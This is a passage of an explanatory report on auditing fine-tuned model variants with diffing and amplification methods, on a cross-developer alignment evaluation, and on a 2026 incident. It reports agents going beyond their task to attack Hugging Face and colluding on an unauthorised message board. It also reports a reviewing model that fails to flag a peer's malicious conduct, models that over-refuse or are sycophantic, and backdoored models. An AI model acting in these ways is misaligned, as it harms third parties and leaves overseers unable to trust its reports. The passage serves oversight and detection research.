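3. They translated the differences into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered unrelated prompts, which exaggerated the effects of the training.
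4. An AI agent used the results to guess what the model had learned.

The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of them, with at most five prompts per model. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method also worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, so a developer could use it to look for traits that passed between variants through unrelated data.

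The method works much less well on the kind of training that distinguishes variants. Broad training into a chat assistant left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of pretraining text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. They suspect the strong traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the one subject every training example shares. OpenAI also expects comparisons of activity to find fewer features that affect behaviour after broader fine-tuning.

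A related method amplifies the difference between two models' outputs. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) combines the scores from before and after training:

amplified = after + α · (after − before)

If training made one token 100 times more likely relative to another, setting α to 0.3 increases its relative likelihood by a further factor of about four. The effect builds up over the course of an answer, so a very rare behaviour can become common enough to notice. The table shows how often three small models gave the answer that Goodfire was looking for.

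| Model | Normal sampling | Amplified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Backdoored model, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

By the end of its training, the second model would comply with the harmful request in 1 of 100 attempts, so amplification gave an early warning. The backdoor was easier to detect than a perfect one would be, because the model occasionally produced its hidden phrase without the trigger. Amplification also greatly exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so after finding one, developers need other tests to measure how often it happens.

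To compare variants A and B, a developer can use A's scores as "after" and B's as "before", then swap them. It can also compare each variant with the base model. How a flaw arose affects what these comparisons can reveal.

| Origin of a flaw in variant A | A compared with B | A compared with the base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's own recipe | Can show it | Can show it |
| Post-training data that A and B share | Largely cancels out | Can show it |
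| The base, but B's recipe removed it | Can show it | Largely cancels out |
| The base, and neither recipe removed it | Largely cancels out | Largely cancels out |

The last row includes a backdoor that every variant inherits from the base model. Finding one would require comparing the variants with a model that lacks it, probably one trained from a different base.

Subtraction doesn't work across different base models, but other methods do. A crosscoder, which is an extra network trained to find features in two models at once, can compare models with different architectures, according to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. However, another article in the same series reports that features that seemed to belong to only one model often had close counterparts in the other, so an apparent difference between two variants may not be real.

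*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the weights instead. Its method keeps only the strongest direction of change between the original and fine-tuned weights, which isolates behaviours that researchers deliberately planted. This method also depends on a shared starting point, and broader training may spread its effects over many directions.

### Checks between developers

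Developers can also test one another's models, which adds a different base model and different testers. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some external safeguards. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported that, in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini seemed at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 had some problem with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them. However,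 they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make up facts.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from using another company's tests. For example, OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour because they went beyond the areas OpenAI prioritised. A developer could get some of this benefit by having separate teams write tests for its variants, although teams at one company may overlook the same things.

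Comparing models from different companies was harder than comparing variants of one base model would be. Anthropic tested tool use with a text-only setup it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. One of OpenAI's test sets came from attacks developed against OpenAI's models, so Claude's good results on it are less impressive. Neither problem would arise among variants that use the same tools and are equally unfamiliar with the tests. The developer could also examine its variants' weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through public interfaces.

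The exchange also relied on a related judge. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score the conversations, usually without telling it which model had produced them. Its scores might still have favored similar models, but o3 often did as well as the Claude models or better, so any such bias was too weak to put Claude ahead.

Bowman and colleagues expect exchanges like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much coordination. The researchers suggest that publishing test materials may be easier to scale. A developer can test its own variants every time it trains a new one, so these internal checks could complement the exchanges.

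### Whether agents restrain or report one another

A reviewer is useful only if it reports the problems it notices. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether models do this without being asked. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

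About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Both models came from the same developer but may not have shared a base model, and most of the agents were copies of one model rather than variants.

Of 533 agents already using an unauthorised message board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. METR found that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent considered the activity malicious and did not take part.

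The agents restrained one another to a limited extent. They developed conventions such as "hold" and "veto" to stop others from interfering with shared work. These conventions helped them coordinate, but an agent that respected a veto on technical grounds might still help with something it knew to be wrong.

METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse over a thousand long agent transcripts, including some from agents that ran the same model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second Sol agent look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

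This does not show that a variant assigned to review a sibling would cover for it. Nobody had asked the agents in the incident to police one another, and many had impossible tasks that encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their willingness to help. Sol's weak reports could also come from poor judgement about long, confusing transcripts rather than sympathy for similar models.

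A developer could separate these explanations with transcripts that contain known misconduct. It would give them to a copy of the offending model, a differently post-trained sibling and an equally capable unrelated model, then compare how often each reported the misconduct. If the sibling reported it no more often than the copy, the different post-training would not have improved the review.
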